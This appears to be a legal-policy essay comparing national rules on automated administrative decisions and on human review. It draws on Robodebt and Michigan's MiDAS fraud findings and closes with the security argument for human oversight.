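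A taxpayer who has lost her job and fallen three months behind with the rent asks the tax office to waive the 2,400 euros she owes. Section 227 of the German Fiscal Code allows this if collecting the tax would be inequitable in the individual case. Somebody has to judge whether her situation is bad enough, and then how much to waive, if anything. Section 155(4) of the code covers tax assessments, not this kind of waiver, and the general test for automated decisions in section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act would exclude it too.

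Even a bound decision can go wrong if an important fact reaches the authority in a form the software cannot read. When the German legislature allowed full automation, it therefore added a duty to section 24 of the Administrative Procedure Act. An authority that uses automatic equipment must take account of facts the person has supplied if they matter to the individual case and the automatic procedure would miss them. If Dahl writes that the register has counted her wages twice, the authority must take account of that even if its program reads only the register.

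A tax return can reach an official in three ways: a risk management system flags it, the office picks it at random, or the taxpayer asks for a human in a special section of the form. The criteria for flagging are confidential. For benefits and other administrative decisions, the law requires authorities to consider relevant facts that applicants report, as it does in tax cases, but does not specify how people should ask for a human to examine their case. If the form has no space for a decisive fact, the applicant may never report it, and the requirement then has no effect.

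All these limits apply to full automation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that German law places few restrictions on software that only prepares or recommends a decision. A housing authority could therefore lawfully use a model to rank requests for a hardship supplement, provided Jonas Berg made the decisions, even if he followed the ranking nearly every time.

### Italy's judges and the law of 2025

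Italian courts developed their own test in disputes over teachers' jobs. An algorithm had assigned and transferred teachers under a 2015 school reform, and the regional administrative court for Lazio held that an algorithm could never provide the guarantees of a fair procedure. In 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, took a different view in another teachers' case. *Italy* (Galetta and D'Ancona, 2026) summarises its two main rulings.

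In judgment 2270 of 8 April 2019 the court accepted decisions without human intervention in "serial or standardised procedures", meaning those that rest on certain and objectively verifiable data and leave no room for discretion. It found that using a computer to sort many applications, under rules humans had written beforehand, was compatible with the constitutional requirement of good administration. The automated process must, however, be open to full judicial scrutiny. Judges, who may be the first people to examine it, must be able to assess every component.

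Judgment 8472 of 13 December 2019 set three conditions. People must be able to learn the algorithm's logic and see its source code. A decision must not rest on an automated process alone, so an official must be able to check it and validate or refute it. The authority must also take technical and organisational measures against errors and discrimination.

The April ruling allows decisions without human intervention, while the December ruling gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on a machine. The two rulings are compatible only if human involvement can come at different times. According to Galetta and D'Ancona, the authority always has to select and verify the algorithm beforehand and keep testing and updating it. On that reading, nobody has to open Dahl's file before the grant goes out, but somebody must have tested the formula and somebody must be able to overturn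 the result.

Italy's Law 132 of 23 September 2025 is stricter. Under Article 14, authorities may use artificial intelligence only in a way that is "instrumental and supportive" of their work, and must respect the decision-making power of the person who "remains solely responsible" for the resulting measures. If a learning system scored Dahl's claim at 83, an Italian authority could show Berg the score but could not let the system refuse the claim.

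Whether Article 14 also applies to Dahl's formula depends on what counts as AI. The law uses the definition in the EU's AI Act, under which an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs. A program that subtracts a quarter of Dahl's income from her rent doesn't do this, because people wrote out every step. Article 14 is better read as leaving such programs under the case law of 2019. Italy uses many of them. For example, its highway code allows automatic detection of speeding and missing insurance, and the Court of Cassation requires only that the detection device have technical approval.

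In public procurement, Article 30 of the Public Contracts Code of 2023 requires contracting authorities to automate their activities where possible, including with AI, and does not limit this to decisions without discretion. Galetta and D'Ancona call the combination "uncharted territory". Article 14 now requires a responsible person at the end of the process, but an official choosing among forty tenders that a model has already ranked may have little left to decide.

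### The European Union's general rule

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, applies to both companies and public authorities. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of housing benefit and a tax assessment both have legal effects.

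The three exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract with the person, decisions to which the person has explicitly consented, and decisions authorised by EU or national law that lays down suitable safeguards. Authorities rely mostly on the third, because people who need a benefit are hardly free to refuse consent. This is one reason Germany requires a legal provision. A further paragraph restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data such as health, which could matter for a housing benefit that depends on disability status.

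The word "solely" is the hardest in the article to interpret. The right would offer little protection if one click by an official were enough to get around it. European data protection authorities have therefore long required the involvement of someone who considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about Schufa, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Schufa sold the scores to banks, whose staff decided whether to lend. The court nevertheless held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank's refusal depended on it to a significant degree, and such decisions are prohibited in principle. Applied to Dahl, this means that if Berg turns down practically every claim with a score above 80, the score counts as an automated decision even though Berg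 signs the refusals.

One commentator cited by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer objects that this weakens legal protection, because it is difficult to prove how much a score influenced a decision. The older criterion was easy to apply, but mainly because it was easy to evade. To prove the score's influence, Dahl would need the authority's records of how often its officials depart from the score. She is unlikely to have them, but a court can order the authority to produce them.

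The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 as a list of the cases in which fully automated decisions are lawful. The change would mainly affect contracts, where a company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it. Public authorities would still need a law that authorizes the automated decision and includes safeguards.

### Sweden, Finland and Slovakia

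Countries under the same EU rule have used the third exception very differently. Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, lists automated decisions beside those that one official or several officials take. It does not exclude discretionary decisions or require a separate provision for each field. The safeguards come from the ordinary duties to investigate a case properly, hear the person and give reasons. In effect, a Swedish authority has to judge whether its software can fulfil those duties. This test may be better than the German one, since it also covers bound decisions with difficult facts, but the authority applies it alone until somebody complains.

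Finland's 2023 reform allows an authority to decide a matter automatically if it has assessed in advance that no part of the matter needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The decision must follow from processing rules that people have drawn up in advance on the basis of the law, which excludes systems that derive their own rules from data. The person affected must generally be able to ask the authority to reconsider, free of charge.

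Unlike the German rule, the Finnish rule divides a decision into parts. Suppose Dahl's benefit included a supplement for particular hardship. Under section 35a, that one discretionary element would prevent the whole decision from being fully automated. In Finland, Berg could assess the hardship and enter the result, and the software could then calculate the total and issue the letter. This uses an official's time where judgment is needed, but the authority must identify those parts beforehand.

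Slovakia has no general legal basis for fully automated decisions. Software could calculate Dahl's 240 euros there, but an official would have to issue the grant. For her grant, this is the most cautious position. However, because Slovakia has never legislated on the matter, it has no rules on which calculations an official may adopt unread, or on how an applicant can have a decisive fact considered if the software leaves it out. An official could approve fifty results with one click and formally comply with the law, but Dahl would have none of the Finnish safeguards.

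### Discretion by computer in Australia

In August 2026 Australia enacted a law that expressly allows computer programs to take discretionary decisions. The law covers the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays more than 50 billion Australian dollars a year to support people with permanent and significant disabilities. Most of the law is about costs and fraud, but one part allows the chief executive officer of the agency that runs the scheme to arrange for programs to take administrative action, including action that involves an "evaluative determination".

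The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) defines an evaluative determination as "a discretion being exercised", "an evaluative judgement being made" or "a state of mind being formed". Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026 and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the NDIS. The Federal Register of Legislation's entry for the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) lists it as Act No. 66 of 2026 and in force.

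Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission on the original bill, called this explicit permission to automate discretion unprecedented in Australian law, as far as they knew. The definition does sound like the opposite of section 35a. The procedure behind it is more restrictive:

1. The provision that gives the power must be on a list. The Act names four sections, on the contents of older support plans, payments, claims and maximum prices. The minister can add others by an instrument that Parliament may disallow.
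2. The CEO must make a written arrangement for the program and cannot delegate this task.
3. For an evaluative determination, the CEO must also issue a "standard operating procedure instrument". It names circumstances in which the determination "must always be made" in a specified way.
4. Those circumstances must be "sufficiently objective in nature" for a program to establish whether they exist.
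5. A human decides any case that falls outside the named circumstances.

A deeming clause then makes the program's action the CEO's own for all purposes.

The examples are modest. A program might approve a claim for cheap assistive equipment if the price is below a set limit, the item is on an approved list and the purchase fits the person's plan. The definition of an evaluative determination is wide enough to also cover a basic condition for paying any claim, which is that the CEO is "satisfied" that an eligible person made it in the right form and on time. Being satisfied is a state of mind, so this counts as evaluative, although a clerk could settle it by checking dates and a list of requirements. The agency processes over 660,000 claims a day, many of them already by computer, and Parliament wanted a clear legal basis for that. A saboteur could also falsify more of these decisions than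 of any other kind.

Under the wording of the Act, the CEO uses the discretion once, for a whole class of cases, and the program only identifies the cases in that class. In an article for UTS (2026), Santow and Sacher put forward the most alarming version of the criticism, that the bill would let computers decide a person's support needs where the case calls for human judgment. The wording answers this criticism because an open-ended judgment about someone's needs could not lawfully pass the fourth step.

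Two of their other objections are stronger. The first concerns unusual cases that match the list. Suppose the instrument provides that a program rejects every claim made after the deadline, and a man files late because he spent three months in hospital. If the law leaves room for an exception, his case needs a human. But the fifth step catches only cases outside the listed circumstances, and lateness is listed, so the program rejects his claim. The German duty to consider what the machine would miss is aimed at such cases, and the Australian procedure has no equivalent before the decision goes out. Afterwards, ordinary rights of review remain, and the CEO can replace an output that is not "correct or preferable". Brennan and colleagues point out that only the CEO can use this power and that nobody can compel its use.

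The second objection is about who draws up the list. The instrument is public, and after an amendment in July 2026 the CEO must publish a draft seven days before making it, but Parliament cannot disallow it. Brennan and colleagues wanted the statute to spell out the objective parts of each decision, and would have allowed automated discretion only where it clearly benefits the person. That exception has merit, because wrongly granting someone a wheelchair cushion does them no harm, while wrongly refusing it may leave them without one for months.

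The Act is also lenient when the agency breaks the rules. The CEO must take all reasonable steps to ensure that programs do only what the CEO could validly do, and notices must disclose that a program acted, but a decision remains valid even if either requirement is not met. In France, by contrast, a missing statement about the algorithm can be enough to annul a decision. Australia justifies its approach on the ground that people need to be able to rely on hundreds of thousands of payments a day. This is convincing for payments but much less so for refusals, and the Act treats both the same way.

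On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would prevent federal agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

### How firm the line is

Most of these rules assume that lawyers can tell a bound decision from a discretionary one before anybody writes the software. Even Dahl's formula, which seems to be a safe case, can be applied in more than one way, because it refers to "income" and incomes vary. Suppose she earns 1,800 euros in January, 2,000 in February and, with overtime, 2,900 in March. If the program applies the formula month by month, she gets 270 euros, then 240, then nothing, because her March income is above the ceiling of 2,600. If it uses her average income of 2,233 euros, she gets 205 euros every month. Over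 the quarter, the first method pays 510 euros and the second 615.

The statute gives the authority no discretion here. "Income" has one correct reading, which a court can determine. But the programmer has to choose a reading before any court has ruled, and the program then applies it to everyone. Officials with paper files would also have had to choose, and some would have read the word differently. Their inconsistency was unfair, but it tended to expose the question, because neighbours could notice that the authority had treated them differently. A program is consistent, so a wrong reading can last for years without creating such differences. The decision remains bound in law, but someone with no legal power to decide may have settled its most important question.

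Conversely, rule-makers can make a decision suitable for a machine by replacing discretion with rules. Brennan and colleagues contrast a benefit for everyone whom a database lists as a citizen with one for citizens "at risk of poverty". They say the first suits a computer, while the second calls for judgment. But if a legislature defined the risk of poverty as an income below 1,200 euros a month, the second would suit a computer too. Italy's culture ministry did something similar when it adopted elaborate formulas for dividing money among the performing arts. Someone still had to judge what a good theatre season is worth when choosing the weights. The Council of State accepted the method and treated the algorithm as an exercise of technical discretion, which courts review only to a limited extent.

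So a decision that is bound when it is issued may still rest on much earlier judgment. It is more useful to know who exercised that judgment and whether an applicant can still reopen it than whether the decision is bound. A legislature that fixes the poverty line at 1,200 euros does so in public and answers to voters, whereas fewer people have a say if an agency fixes it in an instrument or a programmer fixes it in code. The distinction between bound and discretionary decisions is still worth keeping as a first filter, because it stops authorities from automating a waiver like Dahl's outright, but the decisions that pass it may still involve choices.

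Learning systems make the distinction even harder to draw, because they can introduce choices into a decision that had none. Whether Dahl gave false information about her rent is a question of fact with one right answer. A model only estimates the probability that she did, and somebody must choose the score at which the authority refuses. If the authority raises that score from 80 to 95, it will turn away fewer honest applicants but pay more dishonest ones. The statute contains no such trade-off, so whoever chooses the score exercises a discretion that the legislature never granted.

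Section 35a does not address this problem. Its two conditions concern what the law leaves to the authority, so on its wording a learning system could issue a bound decision if a legal provision allowed it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer observe that German authorities mainly use deterministic programs, whose steps people can trace, which may be why the gap has caused little trouble. Finland closes the gap by requiring rules that people wrote in advance, while Italy requires a responsible person to consider the model's output before a decision reaches the citizen. In Italy, Berg would therefore receive the score of 83 and have to decide how much weight to give it.

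## Why a human is said to be needed

Italy's law requires an official, here Jonas Berg, to be involved between the score of 83 and the decision on Marit Dahl's claim. Lawyers would have reasons to want him there even if nobody ever tampered with a system. Some of these reasons require an official to look at every claim, while others require only that Dahl can reach an official when something has gone wrong, which costs far less.

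### Cases the rules do not cover

People write a rule before they see the cases it will govern, so sooner or later someone applies whose situation includes a relevant fact that none of its conditions mentions. Dahl's rent might be high because she has moved to a ground-floor flat while her son recovers from an accident. Berg can notice this and ask whether the law allows for it, but a rule-based program cannot. So a person has to look at the claimant's actual situation if a fair decision must fit it.

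Citron, in *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 article on American agencies, adds that automation can affect which rules an agency adopts. Policies made of simple questions and answers are easy to turn into code, so agencies may choose them even where there are good reasons for subtler ones. In Massachusetts, for example, technology specialists talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. Berg cannot correct this by checking claims, because he has no power to apply an exception that the rule-makers never wrote.

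Defenders of automation can reply that clerks in large offices also follow rules, and that involving a human guarantees little. In Australia's new aged care system, for example, a human assesses the older person and enters the data, but a program calculates the support package, according to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026). The assessor cannot override the result, even in an unusual case.

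Most claims are also ordinary. If forty claims in ten thousand have an odd feature, reading all ten thousand is an inefficient way to find them, and claimants usually know better than any official that their case is odd. Many of these claims would be found by adding a space on the form for other circumstances, backed by a duty like Germany's to consider what the machine would miss. This would still miss people who are too ill to write or who do not realise that a fact matters, so the authority should also automatically send some types of case, such as late claims, to an official.

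Under this argument, a human is needed in every case only where the law requires an individual judgement each time, as with a request to waive a tax debt. For a formula like Dahl's, it is enough that she can easily reach an official with the power to depart from the output.

### A hearing and reasons

Both American and EU law give people a right to be heard before an authority decides against them, and a right to know the grounds for the decision. A person who does not know the grounds has little to say at a hearing, and without a hearing the authority may never learn that its facts are wrong.

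Citron describes how automation can weaken each step. A poor notice discourages people from asking for a hearing. Those who do ask may face a hearing officer who assumes that computers rarely make mistakes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. There may also be nothing to examine, as with the benefit systems in Colorado and Texas, which kept no record of the facts and rules behind each stage of a decision.

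An expert could explain to the hearing officer how the program went wrong. But American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing its cost against how much it is likely to help, and Citron expects this test to rule such experts out. Suppose an expert charges 50,000 euros to examine Dahl's system. No court would order that over a benefit of 240 euros a month. If the same fault affects 5,000 people, the fee is only ten euros per person, but courts don't take this into account because they apply the test to one claimant at a time.

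A platform refused Mrs Ratatouille, a restaurant owner, a pandemic bonus without giving her reasons or a hearing. Her case is hypothetical, but Conticelli explains in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* that its main events come from a real Dutch case. The platform did not let her correct or resubmit her application, and Conticelli points out that nobody will ever know whether she lost the money because of a clerical mistake.

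Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, base their account of adequate reasons on the EU's duty of care, which requires an authority to decide on the most complete, accurate and reliable information possible. They conclude that the reasons for an automated decision should disclose that the tool was used, what information it took into account, how it processed that information and how far its output influenced the result. They are less keen on general descriptions of how a system works, and find early experience with the French disclosure rules unpromising. Dahl's case supports their view, because she would learn little from a description of the software, but a line reading "income 4,000 euros: two entries of 2,000 from the tax register" would show her the mistake at once.

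None of this requires Berg, since a rule-based program can print every figure it used, probably more reliably than he would. Galetta and Hofmann also note that a program could draft a decision quickly, leaving more time for a hearing. Explaining the output of a learning system is harder. Developers can train a second program to compose plausible reasons for an output, but these may not be the considerations that produced it. Officials also rationalise, but a lawyer can at least question them, as Pintarich's lawyers questioned Celantano.

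The hearing itself is a stronger reason to involve a person. Software might recheck the entries if Dahl objects that the register has doubled her wages, but if the authority suspects that her rent receipts are forged and she says they are genuine, somebody has to decide whether to believe her. In a 2014 case about Dutch customs demands, the government argued that there were too many demands to hear everybody first efficiently. The EU's Court of Justice held that the right to be heard applied anyway, although a breach leads to annulment only if the outcome could have been different without it. An authority therefore needs officials available before it decides against people, but they need not examine a decision that gives the claimant everything she asked for, or a refusal that she had a real chance to dispute but did not.

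### One fault in every case

An official who misreads a payslip harms one claimant, but a programmer who builds the same mistake into the software harms every claimant with that kind of payslip, and the decisions may go out faster than anyone can complain. Officials who read individual results would have a chance to stop this early. Australia and the American state of Michigan both took officials out of the process and had to reverse large numbers of decisions.

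### Robodebt

Australian social security law sets many benefits according to what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office, however, holds what employers report, often as one sum for a whole year. Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government used the tax figures to look for overpaid benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A royal commission later investigated it, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces its account of the process:

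1. A computer compared the income that employers had reported with the income that the person had declared.
2. If the two differed, the person received a letter asking for an explanation online. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters.
3. If the person did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period.
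4. Wherever the average was higher than the person could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment. It could add a penalty of 10 percent.
5. The department recovered the money from current benefits, through debt collectors or out of tax refunds.

The third step is called income averaging. In a hypothetical example, a man earns 1,500 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefit for the other half, correctly declaring no income. His employer reports 19,500 dollars for the year. Averaging spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so he appears to have hidden 750 dollars in every fortnight he was on benefit.

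Averaging also shifted the burden of proof. Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details before raising a debt. Under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes for wages earned five years earlier. Some employers had since closed, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

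The department had reason to expect that many people would not answer, because only about 40 percent had made contact in its 2015 pilots. It still fully launched the online version in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it used to review in a year. By 27 January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had been through the online process, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging.

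In-house lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. By the end of May 2017 a tribunal had rejected it as proof of a debt in about 29 decisions, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved the first class-action settlement. The government neither changed the scheme nor appealed to a court for a ruling. It conceded only in November 2019, in a test case. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and had recovered about 751 million dollars, which it later promised to refund, from 381,000 of them. When the commission's report came out, the prime minister gave a higher total of 526,000 people.

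Robodebt was the largest part of a package that the government expected to save 1.7 billion dollars. In 2023 the prime minister quoted the commission's estimate that the scheme had cost 971 million dollars and saved 406 million, a net loss of 565 million (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of up to 548.5 million (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). If the government pays all of it, the net loss will exceed 1.1 billion dollars.

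### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan switched to MiDAS, an automated system for unemployment claims, in 2013. According to Government Technology, the system ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 until 7 August 2015 and made fraud findings on cases dating back to 2007. The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

Many of the wrong findings in Michigan came from averaging wages that were reported by the quarter. Suppose a cook earns 7,800 dollars in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and draws benefit for the other seven. Averaging gives her 600 dollars in every week of the quarter, so she seems to have worked while she claimed. This could support a finding of fraud as well as a demand for repayment, although an average cannot show that she intended to deceive.

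Michigan's Auditor General found that only 8 percent of the unemployment agency's fraud findings had been upheld on appeal and that many people had never received a notice (Michigan Public, 2016). When the agency began rechecking cases that the computer had decided alone, it found 93 percent of the first batch wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency later counted 40,195 such cases that nobody had appealed, of which 85 percent, or about 34,000, were wrong.

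Staff had played some part in another group of cases that the computer had picked out. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 reviewers had rechecked 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent. Of the reversals, 72 percent involved averaged wages.

### What an official would have changed

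In Robodebt, the rule was a more basic fault than the absence of officials. A debt based only on averaging was invalid whoever calculated it. In the manual version that the department ran in 2015, staff also relied on the tax figures to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond. An official who followed those instructions would have produced the same unlawful debts, but more slowly.

The speed did matter, though. The department planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at its old pace of 20,000 files a year. Checking files had limited how many people the department could pursue, and the expected savings depended on removing that limit.

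Officials would also have caught errors unrelated to averaging. The online system sometimes failed to match two versions of an employer's name and counted the earnings twice, as happened to Dahl in the tax register. An officer who telephoned the employer, as officers used to, would probably have found the mistake. The commission concluded that no human meaningfully intervened in calculating or notifying debts during the online phase, so debts based on wrong data went out without review. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, treat this as a reason not to remove human oversight to save money. They are right about the doubled earnings, but oversight could have fixed the averaging only if officers had been free, as they were before 2015, to treat an average as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

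Michigan offers something closer to a comparison, because the agency rechecked both kinds of case. Findings with some staff involvement were wrong about half as often as those the computer made alone. The staff may account for some of that difference, but they may also have handled different cases, since nobody assigned them at random. "Some level of staff involvement" could also mean very little. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the fraud findings were wrong, and most of the reversed findings rested on the averaging that the staff should have questioned.

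In both places, people in authority chose the shortcut and chose to run it without checks. Involving a human in each case remedies the second choice. To remedy the first, an authority needs lawyers who can stop a project, tests on real cases before launch, and somebody who watches the results. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended mostly measures of this sort: plain explanations, a clear path to review, business rules and algorithms open to independent experts, and a body with power to audit automated decisions. It did not ask for an official to approve each decision, although iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes it as saying that a trustworthy system needs "human agency at its centre".

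A frontline official may notice a bad rule before the people who wrote it do. Colleen Taylor, who worked on Robodebt cases, took her concerns to the head of the department, but the scheme continued. The royal commission into the scheme therefore recommended creating ways for frontline staff to give feedback and requiring management to respond to it.

### Someone to answer for the result

A state that takes money from people should have someone who can explain why and who has something to lose if the explanation is bad. Software has no career or reputation to lose. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of California's Supreme Court, warns in The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks* that heavy reliance on programs may spread responsibility between an agency's leaders and whoever or whatever designed the software. Each can then blame the other. Requiring a named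 official to adopt every result would prevent this.

But this official is often the wrong person to blame, as with a letter that merely carries Berg's name. Making him answer for the outcome would mostly protect the people who control the formula, the data and the number of claims he must handle in an hour.

Many people were involved in Robodebt at senior levels. A minister took it to cabinet, departmental heads oversaw it and lawyers advised on it. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible when the royal commission reported, said the former minister blamed one department, which blamed another, which blamed people within it. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. Thousands of documents then came out through the commission, and the claimants used them to allege misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to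 have known they were acting unlawfully or to have been reckless about it.

That claim rested on the conduct of five senior officials: the secretary and a deputy secretary of one department, its chief lawyer, a general manager and a deputy secretary of the other department. None was a compliance officer. Beach thought the claim would be difficult to prove against individuals but saw little difficulty in holding the government liable for what they did. The settlement ended the case without a trial. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also investigated six people the royal commission had referred to it, and published its report in March 2026 (NACC (2026)).

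The claimants needed a record of who had approved the design and what advice those people had received. An official's initials on each of several hundred thousand debts would have added nothing to that record. The accountability argument is therefore a good reason to make named people responsible for a system, both before launch and while it runs. The commission's proposal that cabinet submissions include the relevant legal advice would help to identify those people. The argument supports involving a human in each case only where the decision is a personal judgement, such as whether collecting a tax debt would be unfair, because somebody then has to defend that judgement.

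### Public argument and practical knowledge

Apart from cybersecurity, Cuéllar's other concerns are about how automation affects an agency over the years. People may agree that food should be safe at a reasonable cost and still disagree about which processing plants to inspect. Officials who argue over this and explain their choice to importers and consumers are taking part in democratic politics on a small scale. A program that allocates inspectors makes the same trade-offs, but nobody may notice them, and the program may be unable to explain them.

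He also doubts that removing every human quirk would be an improvement. People tend to give more weight to one person's story than to statistics. This tendency is part of empathy and helps officials explain decisions to the public, though economists may treat it as a bias. How much of it to keep depends on what a society wants from its officials.

American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and let people comment on it. Citron also points out that nobody had that chance when programmers distorted rules while turning them into code for Colorado's benefit system.

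Cuéllar's most practical worry is that agencies will lose expertise. At first a program and experienced officials complement each other. Later the agency relies on the program alone, the officials retire, and recovering what they knew would be expensive. By then the software may also be hard to replace. Michigan stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, but in December 2023 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency was still only promising to replace its computer system, according to its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

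Cuéllar concedes that the public already has few chances to take part in administrative decisions. An agency that published its code and the reasons for its weights might invite more debate than one whose officials decide in private. To meet these concerns, people must argue about the rules in public and enough officials must stay in practice, but no official has to read Dahl's claim in particular. An authority could keep officials in practice by having them decide a random sample of claims, perhaps one in fifty, without seeing the computer's answer. This would also show how often officials and the computer disagree.

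### The case for leaving officials out

There is also a serious case for full automation. Having a human review every case slows decisions, including for claimants who don't benefit from the check. If 240 euros is plainly the right amount, Dahl gains nothing from waiting six weeks for Berg to confirm it, and she may fall behind on her rent. EU law treats a decision within a reasonable time as a right in itself. Galetta and Hofmann cite research from Norway, where software already decides most individual tax assessments, more than 70 percent of applications to the state student loan fund, and most applications for housing benefit.

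Equal treatment may be an even better reason to automate. When hundreds of officials handle the same kind of claim, some are stricter than others, and some may be tired or suspicious of foreign names. A rule-based program gives two claimants with the same figures the same answer, and it cannot favour relatives. Where a statute leaves officials some discretion, fixed criteria can also restrain those who would use it arbitrarily. Anyone who insists on a human in each case has to explain why officials will correct more errors than they introduce through mistakes and prejudice.

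Automation can also save money. Citron, who is wary of it, reports that Florida cut the workforce of its children and families department by 43 percent after automating benefits, and that Texas expected to need 60 percent fewer eligibility workers. A state could spend such savings on higher benefits or on more careful attention to difficult claims.

These are real advantages, but each depends on the rule and the data being right. Robodebt treated people with the same tax record equally, but it was wrong about many of them. Murray and colleagues argue that even a simple program can reflect the prejudices of those who commission it, in this case the view that people on benefits are likely to cheat. The savings disappeared once the government had to refund the money and pay compensation. Learning systems also weaken the argument from consistency because, as Galetta and Hofmann observe, their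 adaptability may make their approach less uniform.

Fast decisions matter most to people who are owed something, such as Dahl, who wants her grant today. Someone accused of fraud does not benefit from hearing about it sooner. The case for full automation is therefore strongest for grants and for simple calculations that anyone can check, and much weaker for debts and penalties that depend on an inference about what someone earned or intended.

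### Is an appeal enough?

Several of the arguments seem to require only that people can reach a human after the decision. Appeals save officials work by directing them to the cases in which somebody has a complaint. But appeals work only if people know about the decision, understand it and have the time and energy to fight it.

In Michigan, appeals resolved only about 7 percent of the fraud cases from the automated period, or 4,955 cases, while in 62,784 others the people concerned did not appeal. Appeals worked rather well for those who made them, since few fraud findings survived, but they did nothing for the rest until the state reviewed its own files. Much the same happened in Australia, where some recipients had moved house and never saw the letter, so their silence was not evidence that they owed the debt.

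An official should therefore examine debts and penalties before the authority issues them, at least when they depend on an estimate or the person has not responded. A refusal like Dahl's lies in between. The authority could send her the figures first, let the software issue the refusal if she confirms them, and pass the claim to Berg if she objects or does not answer. Berg would then spend his time on the claims where he is most likely to find a mistake.

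Even a successful appeal corrects only one decision unless the authority applies the ruling to similar cases. Human tribunal members with full power to set a debt aside rejected income averaging about 29 times, and each time the department kept using the method on everybody else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings in these cases, so most recipients had no way of learning that others had won. The royal commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions when they involve significant points of law, and that the departments report important ones to their most senior officials.

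## How sabotage and malware can alter a decision

Governments had built in or allowed the faults in Robodebt and in Michigan's fraud system. Someone with access to the software could do similar damage on purpose, and the authority might not know. Suppose Marit Dahl's housing authority decides 40,000 claims a month, and an intruder lowers the income ceiling in the program from 2,600 euros to 1,600. If 6,000 eligible people earn between those two amounts, the next monthly run refuses all of them. Each gets a letter in the usual format with a valid signature, and no official has done anything unusual.

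### The security argument

When software issues decisions on its own and the law treats its output as the authority's decision, an intruder who alters the program can exercise legal power without holding an office or deceiving anyone who does. In a paper-based office, someone seeking false refusals would have to corrupt an official, who might handle twenty claims a day alongside colleagues. That official would need 300 working days to issue 6,000 false refusals. An altered program could issue them overnight, and each would stand until someone had it set aside. Supporters of human control conclude that a system should not be able to turn its own output into a decision, and that someone outside it must be able to check the results and stop it.

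An attacker can also make the program pay out too much. Refused claimants complain, so a lowered ceiling would probably be discovered soon after the letters arrived. Grants to invented claimants could continue until an audit, because nobody who knows about them is harmed. Small changes in either direction are hard to notice. If the program paid 57 percent of the excess rent instead of 60, Dahl would get 228 euros instead of 240. She might never check, but over 20,000 similar claims the difference would total 240,000 euros a month.

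Cuéllar, the Californian judge, counts security among four problems with "cyberdelegation", his word for relying on computer programs to make government decisions. His example in The Regulatory Review is the US Environmental Protection Agency. Using programs and constant data-gathering to decide where to enforce the law might reduce pollution, but an attacker could corrupt the enforcement process or, at worst, exploit the same weaknesses to damage industrial infrastructure. Such risks are much harder to put in a budget than savings on staff, and he writes that agencies may be tempted to ignore them because nobody has a good way to quantify them.

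Bailey (2016), in *Robo-Bureaucrats*, a magazine article about Cuéllar's work, notes that intruders had already taken personal data from several American agencies, and expects worse results if they enter systems that can issue orders and impose fines. Bailey adds that people who dislike an automated financial adviser can go elsewhere, but people who need the Department of Veterans Affairs cannot. Both writers are reasoning about what could happen, and neither article cites a case in which an intruder changed an agency's decisions.

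Among administrative lawyers, Pilving and Mikiver (2020) come close to the argument in *A Kratt as an Administrative Body*. They warn that careless or malicious implementation could easily make learning systems break the law or treat people arbitrarily. Among the qualities that data for such systems need, they put security "above all", both for the data used to train a system and for the data it later processes. They also note that any error rate has a larger effect when a system makes many decisions.

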